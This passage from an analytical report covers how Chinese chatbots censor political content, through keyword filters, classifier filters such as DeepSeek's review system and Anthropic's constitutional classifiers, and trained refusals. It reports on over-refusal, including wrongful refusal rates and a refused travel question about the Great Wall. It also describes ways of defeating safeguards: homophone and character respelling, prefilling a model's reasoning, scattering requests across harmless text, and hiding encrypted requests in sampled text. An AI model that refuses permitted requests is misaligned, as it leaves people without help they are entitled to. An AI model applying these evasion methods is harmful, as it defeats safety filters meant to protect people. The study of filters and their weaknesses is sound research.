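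The tests provide little evidence about trained refusals. An output filter acts only after the model has begun to answer, so the model had not refused the 197 questions. For the 41 input-blocked questions, an attempt counted as a success if it got past the filter, even if the model then replied with the official account.

Hombert had expected DeepSeek to fix the weakness soon. It was evidently still there after the March measurements, on all five services.

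### How a censor can respond, and what it costs

The simplest response is to add more terms to the keyword list. This works well against famous code words, because censors also know the expressions that millions of people understand. Most of the input filters already caught "May 35th", the code for June 4, and "The Song of the Grass Mud Horse" triggered DeepSeek's. The Decoder reports that after the e-reader maker Boox switched its assistant to a Chinese model, the assistant blocked even mentions of Winnie the Pooh, a nickname for Xi. But only the model has to understand a chatbot user's disguise, so the user can invent a new one for each conversation, and the weekly keyword update that the security standard recommends comes too late.

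A filter could match words by sound instead, which would catch new homophones but also a great deal of innocent text. Michigan Public (2024) reports that censors took down a Chinese blogger's question about how to clean a flask, which used words that sound like Xi Jinping's name. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues counted how often their homophones occurred in ordinary posts and estimated that each censored keyword would produce about 47,000 false matches a day on Weibo. For the 422 keywords in their data, that comes to nearly 20 million a day, or about 20% of everything posted. The total counts a post twice if it matches two keywords, so the true share would be somewhat lower. Checking the matches by hand would take more than 15 hours per keyword per day.

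Normalising the text takes fewer resources. Before the filter runs, a program removes invisible characters, closes up separated letters and turns digits and foreign look-alikes back into the usual letters. *Baszta* (2026) tested this on a Polish safety classifier with six kinds of respelling. The respellings changed 8.7% of the classifier's decisions, and normalising the text first cut this to 3.0%. For look-alike letters, the figure fell to zero. Normalising the output in a similar way would probably have caught the DeepSeek answers of early 2025, which used a regular, easily reversed code. It would not help much against Chinese homophones, because a Chinese syllable can stand for dozens of characters, whereas a digit 3 in the middle of an English word almost certainly stands for E. A program that tries to restore the original spelling therefore faces the same ambiguity as one that matches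 by sound.

Companies can also train a classifier filter on disguised text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small filter model, tested on Russian, that at first missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed as if on the wrong keyboard layout. After its developers corrected the training examples and changed their mix, it missed 12.5%. But the finished model flagged 500 of 3,599 altered harmless requests (13.9%), compared with 69 of 4,234 unaltered ones (1.6%). Over successive rounds of training, reducing one kind of error repeatedly increased the other.

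Large language models have the same difficulty when they act as moderators. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 recent models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5, Chinese posts with split characters or look-alike symbols from other scripts. Some posts contained insults or hate speech, and others were harmless. Two people who saw the altered characters without any context identified 99% of them correctly. Compared with their results on the normal text, the models' rate of missed harmful posts rose by 6.1 percentage points, and their rate of wrongly flagged harmless posts rose by 4.7 points. Of the posts they had judged correctly in normal text, they judged only 75.7% correctly in altered form. Warning the models about deliberate disguises helped by one or two points.

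When Wang and colleagues disguised only the words that didn't matter to the decision, false alarms rose by 4.8 points, almost as much as when they disguised the words that did. Odd writing therefore seems to make some models more likely to flag a post, whatever it is about. A company could block anything that looks strange, but Wang and colleagues advise against it because dialect, mixed scripts, playful typography and careless writing also look strange.

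Blocking text that has digits in place of vowels would annoy fewer users in a chatbot than on social media, because few people have an innocent reason to want a chatbot's answer about history spelled that way. An output filter that did this would still miss abbreviations and substitute words, which look like normal writing.

The Chinese government has tried to discourage people from disguising words. In October 2024 the internet regulator and the Ministry of Education began a campaign against language that distorts the "sound, form, and meaning" of words, according to *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (Jiang, 2024) in the state newspaper China Daily. The official reason was to protect children. Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language* reported that the targets included homophones used as code. China Digital Times found that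 many users who commented on the announcement blamed government censors and the large platforms. The campaign concentrated on trending lists and home pages, so it has little bearing on what someone types to a chatbot in private.

### Whether trained refusals hold up better

One would expect trained refusals to survive respelling better than keyword filters do, because a model that can read a disguised question can also recognise that the subject is forbidden. However, companies train refusals mostly on normally written requests, and *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) explains that a model may become more vulnerable as a request moves further from those examples. It may understand an oddly spelled question without having learned to refuse questions in that form.

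The closest test is *CSSBench*, by Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026). They ran ten small Chinese models on their own machines, without the companies' filters, and asked harmful questions both in plain Chinese and disguised with pinyin, homophones, mixed-in symbols or zero-width characters. About 150 questions concerned "public and political safety", and the table gives the share of these that got an unsafe answer. The paper reports the rate for disguised questions and the relative change, and the rate for plain questions is calculated from those two figures.

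| Model | Plain wording (calculated) | Disguised wording | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-1B | 27% | 39% | +44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 32% | +12% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30% | 35% | +16% |
| Pangu-7B | 31% | 36% | +14% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32% | 43% | +33% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 39% | 32% | −17% |
| MiniCPM4-0.5B | 39% | 36% | −8% |
| MiniCPM4-8B | 40% | 36% | −9% |
| Hunyuan-0.5B | 41% | 37% | −9% |
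| Hunyuan-7B | 42% | 35% | −17% |

On average, disguising the questions made almost no difference. The models gave unsafe answers to about 35% of the plain questions and 36% of the disguised ones. The five models that did best on plain questions got worse when the questions were disguised, and the other five improved. Better judgement probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a small model may misread a disguised word and give a harmless answer to a different question. Politics was not the weakest area. Disguises doubled Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe answers about adult content but raised its political rate by only 12%, or about five questions.

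The comparison with the filters is loose. Another AI model, Qwen3Guard, classified which answers were unsafe, and its criteria may not match what the Chinese rules forbid. Some questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, where a model can give the wrong answer by guessing. None of the ten models has more than 8 billion parameters, so they are much weaker than the models behind the big chatbots. Larger models should be better both at reading disguised text and at recognising what it hides. Even so, the contrast with keyword filters is large, because respelling eventually defeated the filters on every blocked question, while these models' refusals were already unreliable without respelling and became only slightly less reliable with it.

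Tests in English give mixed results, and none concern politics. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Base64, ROT13 and the removal of all vowels obtained harmful answers from five open-weight models only 1.3% of the time on average. Removing vowels worked best, succeeding 9% of the time on Llama 3 8B. Base64 and ROT13 almost never worked, but small models are bad at decoding them, so some of these failures may be due to the model not understanding the request rather than refusing it. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) found success rates of 52–54% for zero-width characters and for hidden marks that reverse the direction of text, but results varied greatly between models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b resisted nearly everything. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model held up better than its 14- and 32-billion-parameter models,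 which suggests that training matters more here than size.

Full encoding may even be a poor choice against a filter that judges meaning. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes one that caught all 100 harmful prompts written in Base64. Respelling a few words is less conspicuous, and the model can still interpret the sentence easily.

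## Filters that judge meaning instead of words

A classifier filter is a model, usually smaller than the one that writes the answers, that estimates how likely a text is to break the rules. It learns from examples instead of matching text against a list of words, so it can catch a forbidden question in wording that nobody predicted.

### Examples, a score and a threshold

To build a classifier, a company collects texts, labels each one as allowed or forbidden, and adjusts the model until its scores match the labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, describes how the company labelled responses to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe and trained a model to tell them apart. DeepSeek used the scores to reward R1 for safe answers during training, but a live filter can use the same kind of score to block any text that scores above a threshold the company has chosen.

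Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 questions a day, 100 of which ask for forbidden political content, and the filter gives each question a score between 0 and 1. The table shows what might happen at three thresholds, using invented figures.

| Block if the score is above | Forbidden questions blocked, of 100 | Permitted questions blocked, of 9,900 | Share of all blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
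| 0.2 | 98 | 495 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 70 | 10 | 13% |

At the middle threshold, the filter allows 99% of the permitted questions, but more than half of the questions it blocks are permitted ones because permitted questions far outnumber forbidden ones. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes most of the over-blocking but lets through 30 forbidden questions instead of 10. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a company that wants fewer of both needs a better classifier. The lowest threshold blocks 5% of the permitted questions, which is also the limit on wrongful refusals in the Chinese security standard.

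A company can also skip the labelling and ask a general-purpose language model whether a text breaks a set of written rules. It can change these rules in minutes. But every check requires running a large model, and if the model answers only yes or no, the company has no threshold to adjust. DeepSeek uses this method in its own service.

### DeepSeek's keyword check and model review

DeepSeek describes its "risk control system" in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). After each exchange, a program compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer to DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's large models, with instructions for reviewing them. The service keeps or retracts the answer based on that review.

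This design lets the company use a long, crude keyword list without blocking many harmless answers. A tourist's question about the opening hours of Tiananmen Square might match the list, but V3 can classify the answer as harmless and leave it in place.

The instructions contain 11 standards, mostly on matters such as violence, discrimination, privacy and bad financial advice. One warns V3 that users may try role-play, leading questions and other tricks, and tells it to judge the answer unsafe if they worked. Another says only that responses should comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". China's political rules presumably fall under this standard, but the instructions name no forbidden political topics. V3 has to rely on its training to identify them, so the political part of the review can be only as accurate as what V3 learned about what the authorities forbid. Some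 other standards could also affect political answers, including bans on harsh criticism, on creating "extreme social division" and on explaining how to get around network restrictions.

The keyword check is the weak point. As DeepSeek describes the system, a disguised question that matches no keyword never reaches V3, even if V3 could easily have identified its meaning. The warning about tricks therefore helps only if the request still contains a listed word. Otherwise, only R1's own training can prevent an answer. DeepSeek's jailbreak test was unlikely to expose this gap, because the company added ready-made jailbreak instructions, drawn from a collection of 2,232, to its existing test questions, which presumably left the keywords in place. In the supplement, DeepSeek reports that the system made the service much safer on this test, but that the service also refused far more often.

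DeepSeek probably runs other filters that the supplement doesn't mention, because a review after each exchange can't have caused the input blocks and interrupted answers that Ablove and colleagues recorded. It most likely also checks questions and answers directly against keyword lists, so a disguised question can still fail if the model answers it in normal spelling.

### A leaked dataset and a map of forbidden meanings

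Two other pieces of evidence suggest that Chinese companies already sort political material by meaning, but neither clearly shows a chatbot using a classifier filter.

One is a leaked dataset that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. It is about 300 gigabytes and contains 133,000 items, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). The most useful account is China Media Project's *China’s AI Content Dragnet* (2025), which analysed a small part of the data. The project could not confirm that Baidu had created the dataset, or establish whether a company or a regulator had chosen its categories.

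Each item contains an article and an instruction telling a language model to act as a "data annotator for public sentiment management" and assign the article to one of 38 categories. The three highest-priority categories are military matters, social developments and current affairs. The only specific example in the list is Taiwan's political situation, under current affairs. Most of the articles date from February to December 2024.

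The instruction's stated purpose is "public opinion monitoring", an established industry in China that tracks online discussion for local governments and other clients. The model identifies an article's subject but doesn't decide whether to allow it. The military category included an official bulletin about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers and a since-deleted article that called the region around North Korea a "powder keg", so a filter that blocked the whole category would block the government's own news. The sorting was also uneven, with reports of officials sentenced for corruption appearing under both social developments and current affairs.

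Global Voices mentions the dataset while explaining how Chinese models are trained to censor themselves, but China Media Project's account doesn't connect it to a chatbot. The dataset does show that someone was using language models to label political material in bulk. Labelling is a large part of building a classifier, so the same method could reduce the work of training a political filter.

The other piece of evidence does concern a chatbot. In November 2025, the newsletter Gazzetta put "hundreds" of questions about labour rights and politics to DeepSeek in traditional Chinese and watched which answers disappeared. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* argues that the service blocks certain meanings whatever words express them. The testers rewrote the same content in different ways and found four recurring boundaries:

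- DeepSeek explained social pressure as a technical problem but deleted answers that presented it as a threat to those in power.
- It discussed strikes and protests, which end, but not independent unions and movements, which last.
- It described what official complaint channels do but not the suggestion that officials designed them as theatre.
- It allowed demands for better pay within the existing system but not demands to change the system.

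This is a plausible description of what Chinese censors care about, but it is weak evidence for a filter that responds to meaning, because the paired versions differ in wording as well as framing. The blocked versions contain phrases such as "regime collapse" and "independent trade unions", and the versions that passed do not. A filter that matched combinations of keywords could produce the same results, including letting the word "strike" through only some of the time. Gazzetta also describes how to get content through by replacing particular phrases with milder ones. A better test would keep the sensitive words and change only the meaning, for example by using them in a sentence that praises the government.

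Gazzetta also doesn't report the exact number of questions, the blocking rates or how many times each version was repeated. Because DeepSeek's output filter is so inconsistent, some of the differences between paired versions could be due to chance.

Keyword matching is a simpler and better-supported explanation for the pattern than DeepSeek's published design, although that design could also produce it. A word such as "strike" might send the exchange to V3, which would then judge the framing. But the published review begins only after the exchange is over, and the testers saw answers disappear in mid-sentence.

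### What a well-funded classifier can do

The best public evidence on what classifier filters can achieve comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It built filters to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then paid outsiders to try to break them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of school chemistry, for example, and forbid advice on buying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers of each kind. The researchers added variations by translating the examples, rewording them and putting them into known jailbreaks, then trained two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's question, and the other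 updates its score for the answer after each token the model writes, so it can stop the answer once the score crosses a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version of its filter and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. About 183 of them actively took part. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, so Anthropic could not have used it in a real product.

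One report appeared to show a bypass of the system, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The Chinese services leak text for a similar reason. Even when a filter correctly flags an answer, the software around it can deliver text too early or stop it too late.

Sharma and colleagues then trained an improved version of the classifiers on chemical weapons alone, with many more examples of permitted content. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to below 5%, even though the test used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

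A separate comparison suggests that the classifiers blocked far more attempts than the model's trained refusals did. On a random sample of the outsiders' attempts, a model with no safety training revealed the information 16% of the time. Training it to refuse reduced this only to 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The comparison somewhat overstates the classifiers' advantage, because many attackers had reworded their questions until they looked harmless, and trained refusals are poor at catching such questions.

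In later tests, Anthropic found two ways around this design. Attackers could scatter a request through a long, harmless text for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in substitute words that made sense only to someone who had seen the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. Because this classifier took a lot of compute, they ran a lighter check first and sent only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier.

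In the final version, the first-stage check is a "probe", a simple formula that uses numbers the protected model already computes while writing its answer, so it takes almost no extra computation. It also makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, so the two work better together than either does alone. During a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

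The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
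| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, full classifier if needed | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and full classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computing power needed. The differences in robustness rest on few cases, because attackers found 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious jailbreaks against the four designs. At the first design's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the last one would have produced about four, so finding only one could be partly luck. No attack on the last design got answers to all eight questions, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of work. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks against the third design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

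### Why politics is harder than chemical weapons

Cunningham and colleagues show that a classifier can catch nearly all serious attacks while refusing one request in 2,000. A political filter would probably do much worse, partly because a much smaller leak would count as a failure.

Someone building a weapon needs accurate, detailed answers to a long series of questions, and disguising the conversation tends to make those answers less accurate. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, it answered 74.2% correctly in plain text, but only 49% and 32.3% under two kinds of disguise. By contrast, someone who wants to know whether soldiers shot protesters in 1989 needs only one sentence, even a clumsy one. Anthropic can call its filter a success if the attacker gets a vague or partial answer, but a similar answer about politics could break the Chinese rules.

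Training averages the probe's score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one suspicious word in a harmless text doesn't trigger a block. This suits weapons instructions, which run to many sentences. But a forbidden political claim may be only a few words long, and the harmless text around it would pull the average down. A censor could average over fewer tokens or lower the blocking threshold, but would then block more harmless answers.

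The line between permitted and forbidden content is also harder to draw in politics than in chemistry. Few people ask Claude about anything close to chemical weapons, which helps to keep the overall refusal rate low, but Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Permitted and forbidden political questions are closer together, because the Chinese rules require answers on the same subjects that they restrict. The people who label the training examples have to guess where the line is, and a classifier trained on inconsistent guesses will be inconsistent too.

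What counts as forbidden political content can also change overnight, unlike the facts about nerve agents. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) gives an example from September 2025, when a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Discussion of "150 years old" surged on Chinese social media before censors suppressed it. According to one user, a joking message about "immortality" never reached a colleague on the messaging service WeChat. A day earlier, neither phrase would have been an obvious target, and no set of labelled examples would have marked them as forbidden.

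Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, also points to what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". When a state punishes dissent, people censor themselves or use coded language, which leaves fewer clear examples for a classifier to learn from. Foreign social media can fill only part of the gap, because people there discuss Chinese politics in a different style. Law concludes that censors will still need human reviewers for ambiguous cases.

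These arguments concern social media, and they are weaker for chatbots. Anthropic's method doesn't need posts by real dissidents, because a language model can use a list of rules to write as many examples as the company wants. A company that reviews answers with a general-purpose model, as DeepSeek does, can respond to a new scandal by adding a line to the instructions. A coded question is useful only if the chatbot understands it, and an equally capable filter could probably understand it too. But someone still has to notice the scandal, decide what is forbidden and write the rule. Until then, the filter can apply only general principles, and a company can't have a person check every doubtful answer while the user waits.

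DeepSeek's published tests don't show how accurate its filter is on politics. The company wrote 1,120 questions in 28 categories, and the category closest to political speech is "threats to national security". That category has 40 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and the published results combine its scores with those for drugs, gambling and other crimes.

A company with Anthropic's resources could probably build a political classifier that catches most homophones and euphemisms, a big improvement on the keyword filters in the Chinese services. It is much less likely to match Anthropic's refusal rate. A strict threshold would block many of the political answers that Chinese rules require, and a loose one would let through single sentences the rules forbid.

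### What a weaker filter cannot catch

Better training can't remove every gap in a filter that has less computing power than the model it guards. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no filter on the user's question can reliably tell harmful requests from innocent ones if the filter runs much faster than the model.

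The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. One version takes a number *r*, squares it *t* times in a row, and after each step keeps only the remainder on division by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

Anyone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1).

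For example, let *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Without the primes, the solver has to work through ten squarings, which give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. With the primes, the setter calculates that 2^10 is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the solution is 2^4, or 16. In practice, *n* is too large for anyone to find its prime factors, and *t* is large enough that the squarings take as long as the setter wants.

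The attacker encrypts a forbidden request, using the puzzle's solution as the key, and hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking message. Language models choose their words partly with random numbers, so the attacker generates the message with a language model and replaces those numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request. The receiving model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the numbers from random ones, so it has no grounds for blocking the message.

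The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which is a common assumption in cryptography, and that innocent messages vary enough to hide one. Its least realistic assumption is a model that performs all this decoding. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the proof and accept that its behaviour may be contrived. An ordinary chatbot doesn't search its users' word choices for hidden puzzles. The theorem therefore rules out a fast question filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model, but it doesn't rule out one that works for a particular Chinese chatbot.

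In two further versions, the model shares a secret with the attacker or publishes an encryption key, and even a filter with far more computing time than the model fails. But such a model would have to help users evade its own filter, and a company trying to enforce state rules has no reason to build one.

The result for output filters is also weaker in this setting than in theory. It covers filters that run for longer than the model itself, but only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harmful answers are easy to identify. Many political violations are easy to identify, at least in ordinary language. A competent reader, human or machine, can tell that a paragraph describes soldiers killing protesters. Deciding whether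 a paragraph harms the nation's image is harder because the rule is vague.

Given the proofs, a company has two main options besides training the model itself. It can use a filter that looks inside the model, as Anthropic's probe does, or one about as capable as the model. To enforce content rules with the second kind, a company can have the same model write an answer under one set of instructions and check it under another. DeepSeek does something close to this, since V3 and R1 share a base model. Ball and colleagues' objection that a company with such a capable filter might as well use it to answer the questions is therefore weak for content rules.

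Users can often exploit the gap in ability with just a homophone, without a time-lock puzzle. DeepSeek could remove much of this gap by sending every exchange to V3, whether or not the question contains a keyword, but it would then have to pay to run a second large model on every conversation.

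## Refusals and official answers trained into the model

A company can avoid the gap in ability between a filter and the model it guards by training the model itself to withhold forbidden content. The same model then interprets a disguised question and produces the reply. Because the training changes the model's parameters, it still has an effect when someone runs the model without filters.

### How training changes an answer

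Developers train a chatbot's model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, which gives it most of its knowledge. Developers then train it on questions paired with suitable replies, and finally reward it for replies that people or other models rate highly. A company can teach the model to refuse forbidden questions by pairing them with an apology, or to give a scripted answer by pairing them with an official statement. Either way, the training makes the chosen reply more likely and other replies less likely, but it doesn't delete what the model learned earlier.

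A few examples can be enough to train a model to avoid a political topic. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small Alibaba model on 1,000 reasoning problems plus up to 30 questions about Taiwan, paired with scripted answers from DeepSeek's R1. With all 30, the model withheld a real answer to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). The rate was 82% with ten scripted answers and 98.5% with ten copies of one fixed refusal, perhaps because a single sentence is easier to memorise.

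The training barely changed the model's scores on mathematics and science tests, but it led the model to withhold answers on political subjects other than Taiwan and sometimes to skip its reasoning on ordinary science questions. Training can over-block, as a filter can, because the company doesn't fully control which questions the model will treat as similar to the training examples.

### Withheld knowledge and missing knowledge

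A jailbreak can only release knowledge that the model gained from its training data. The Chinese models clearly have that knowledge for the best-known forbidden subjects. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, asked R1 about the Tiananmen Square protests, and it replied that it wasn't sure how to approach this type of question and suggested mathematics or coding instead. When the researchers wrote the first few words of its reasoning for it, R1 described the protesters' demands, the declaration of martial law and the large number of casualties.

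Even without any such help, the answers of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B reveal that it has learned facts it sometimes misstates. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* assembles 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong and Xinjiang that the model sometimes answers falsely and sometimes correctly. A model that lacked the facts would be unlikely to get them right so often by chance.

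Censored training data can bias a model even if its developer never tries to restrict it. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) call this "censorship bias" in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. They searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for pre-training, for 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls, and found text from 325 of them.

The three researchers then asked seven American models to describe 582 censored keywords, 500 people whom China had detained for political reasons, 65 other sensitive topics and, for comparison, 491 random nouns. They made each request in the same Chinese words, once in simplified characters and once in traditional ones. When asked about the Uyghurs in traditional characters, ChatGPT described surveillance, camps and genocide. Asked in simplified characters, it described music, dance and festivals, and ended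 with a sentence about "some tense relations" with Han people.

The researchers measured the difference with a classifier trained to tell articles in Baidu's censored encyclopedia from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. For GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and two Gemini models, it classified significantly more answers in simplified Chinese than in traditional Chinese as resembling censored text. Llama's answers also differed on the random nouns, so politics may not explain its result. GPT-4o Mini and two Claude models showed no such bias on this test. Ahmed and colleagues say they cannot prove the cause, because companies don't disclose their training data and the people who use the two scripts also differ in culture.

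Fortune (2026) reports more direct evidence that state-approved text can change a model's answers. After researchers trained a model on 64,000 extra examples of state-scripted text, its answers described China as democratic and invoked the Party's concept of "people's democracy". The baseline model's answers described China as an autocracy.

But biased data can still contain the forbidden facts. ChatGPT gave information about the camps in one script but not the other, so a user could get it by changing the script. Facts about a small local protest or a little-known prisoner are more likely to be missing altogether, because censors may have removed most of what anyone wrote about them. A jailbreak can then produce a detailed but made-up answer. A researcher who counts every detailed answer as a success would overstate how much forbidden information the jailbreak had released.

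### DeepSeek-R1 without the company's filters

Naseh and colleagues did the most detailed study of these trained responses. They ran R1 outside DeepSeek's service, so the company's filters could not have produced the results. To find sensitive subjects, they used 1,965 articles that Chinese censors had removed and the website China Digital Times had archived. They collected questions on these subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write others. They kept only the questions that none of three American models flagged as harmful and that R1 did not really answer. This left 10,030 questions in English.

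R1 gave a scripted answer to 97.3% of these questions and refused the other 2.7%. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China "since ancient times" and that reunification would surely come. The researchers chose these questions because they were censored, so the percentages describe the form the censorship took and can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors political questions.

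A second test comes closer to measuring that. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, this time without discarding the ones R1 answered. R1 withheld a real answer to all 30 questions on 66 subjects, and to more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign that led to a famine.

R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the censored replies, the reasoning section was empty and the official text or refusal followed immediately. This suggests that training attached a ready-made reply to certain kinds of questions, rather than that the model reasoned its way to the Party's position. When the researchers wrote the start of R1's reasoning themselves, it fully answered 97.86% of the 10,030 questions. This method only works for users who can write the start of the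 model's output.

Censorship also varied with the language of the question. When the researchers translated all 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. Some decline was likely in any retest, because they had kept only questions that R1 censored when first asked in English. But that cannot easily explain the large differences between the three translations. DeepSeek may have put less effort into training the model in Korean and Farsi, or the training may have carried over only partly from Chinese and English.

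Not every Chinese model at the time behaved like R1. DeepSeek-V3 gave scripted answers to 12.9% of the same questions and refused 0.5%. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions, although it was much stricter on the company's own website. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output censored almost none of the questions.

R1's answers can differ depending on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics with those of mostly Western models. DeepSeek's own version differed consistently from the other models, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. This could happen if one host makes the model reason before every answer, or if the hosts run different versions of R1.

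### Refusal rates for nine models

In a broader comparison, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, some in 2023 and others in 2025. The questions came from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. For nearly every model, they asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

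The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. A "completely inaccurate" answer is one that leaves out the key parts of the correct answer.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | about 36% | about 22% |
| Baidu's Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | about 8% |
| American models | 0–2.8% | 6–10%, GPT models only |

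All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but these differences were much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu therefore conclude that the language of the training data can't fully explain that gap. The gap also shrank on the 30 least sensitive questions, which would be surprising if the Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least. That fits with regulation driving refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model and has academic origins.

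Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question, as when a model replied that there was no official information in China identifying Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, as when an account of internet management never mentioned the Great Firewall. One model described the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A single answer like this isn't enough to tell whether the model withheld the facts or lacked them, and American models also give made-up answers.

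The study cannot fully separate trained refusals from filters, because Pan and Xu queried models through programming interfaces, which can have their own filters. They recorded a refusal when no reply came back, or when the reply was under 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". A filter's preset apology would also meet that definition.

DeepSeek refused about 36% of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, but when Naseh and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1 model themselves, refusals made up only 0.02% of its censored replies in Chinese. A filter on the interface could account for much of the gap, though the questions were different and the versions may have been too. DeepSeek also refused a request for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suspect this was because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao, in which case either the model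 or a filter was over-blocking.

### How often the same question gets the same refusal

Ablove and colleagues mainly studied filters on five Chinese services, but they also noticed some refusals that the models themselves had generated: 36 from DeepSeek, 11 from Doubao, eight from Kimi and two from Qwen. The refused questions included what happened during the Great Leap Forward and, in Chinese, how to get around the Great Firewall.

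On average, a question that drew such a refusal did so in about three of the five runs. Trained refusals were much less consistent than the input filters, which blocked the same questions every time, and slightly more consistent than the output filters. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of refusal, a user who asks three times has a 78% chance of avoiding a refusal at least once (1 − 0.6³). The reply could still be a scripted answer, or an output filter could block it.

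Scripted answers can be inconsistent too. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in simplified Chinese why China had dismissed its foreign minister Qin Gang. One answer described the dismissal as a "normal cadre rotation". The other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair, so a user who asked only once would probably have seen those reports mentioned.

These are side observations from a study of something else, and they cover few questions. They fit the other evidence on DeepSeek, whose website was then running V3, a model Naseh and colleagues found far less censored than R1. On most of their subjects, R1 gave no real answer to any of the 30 differently worded questions, so a company can evidently train a model to be much more consistent than these services were in March 2025.

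### Are developers replacing refusals with official answers?

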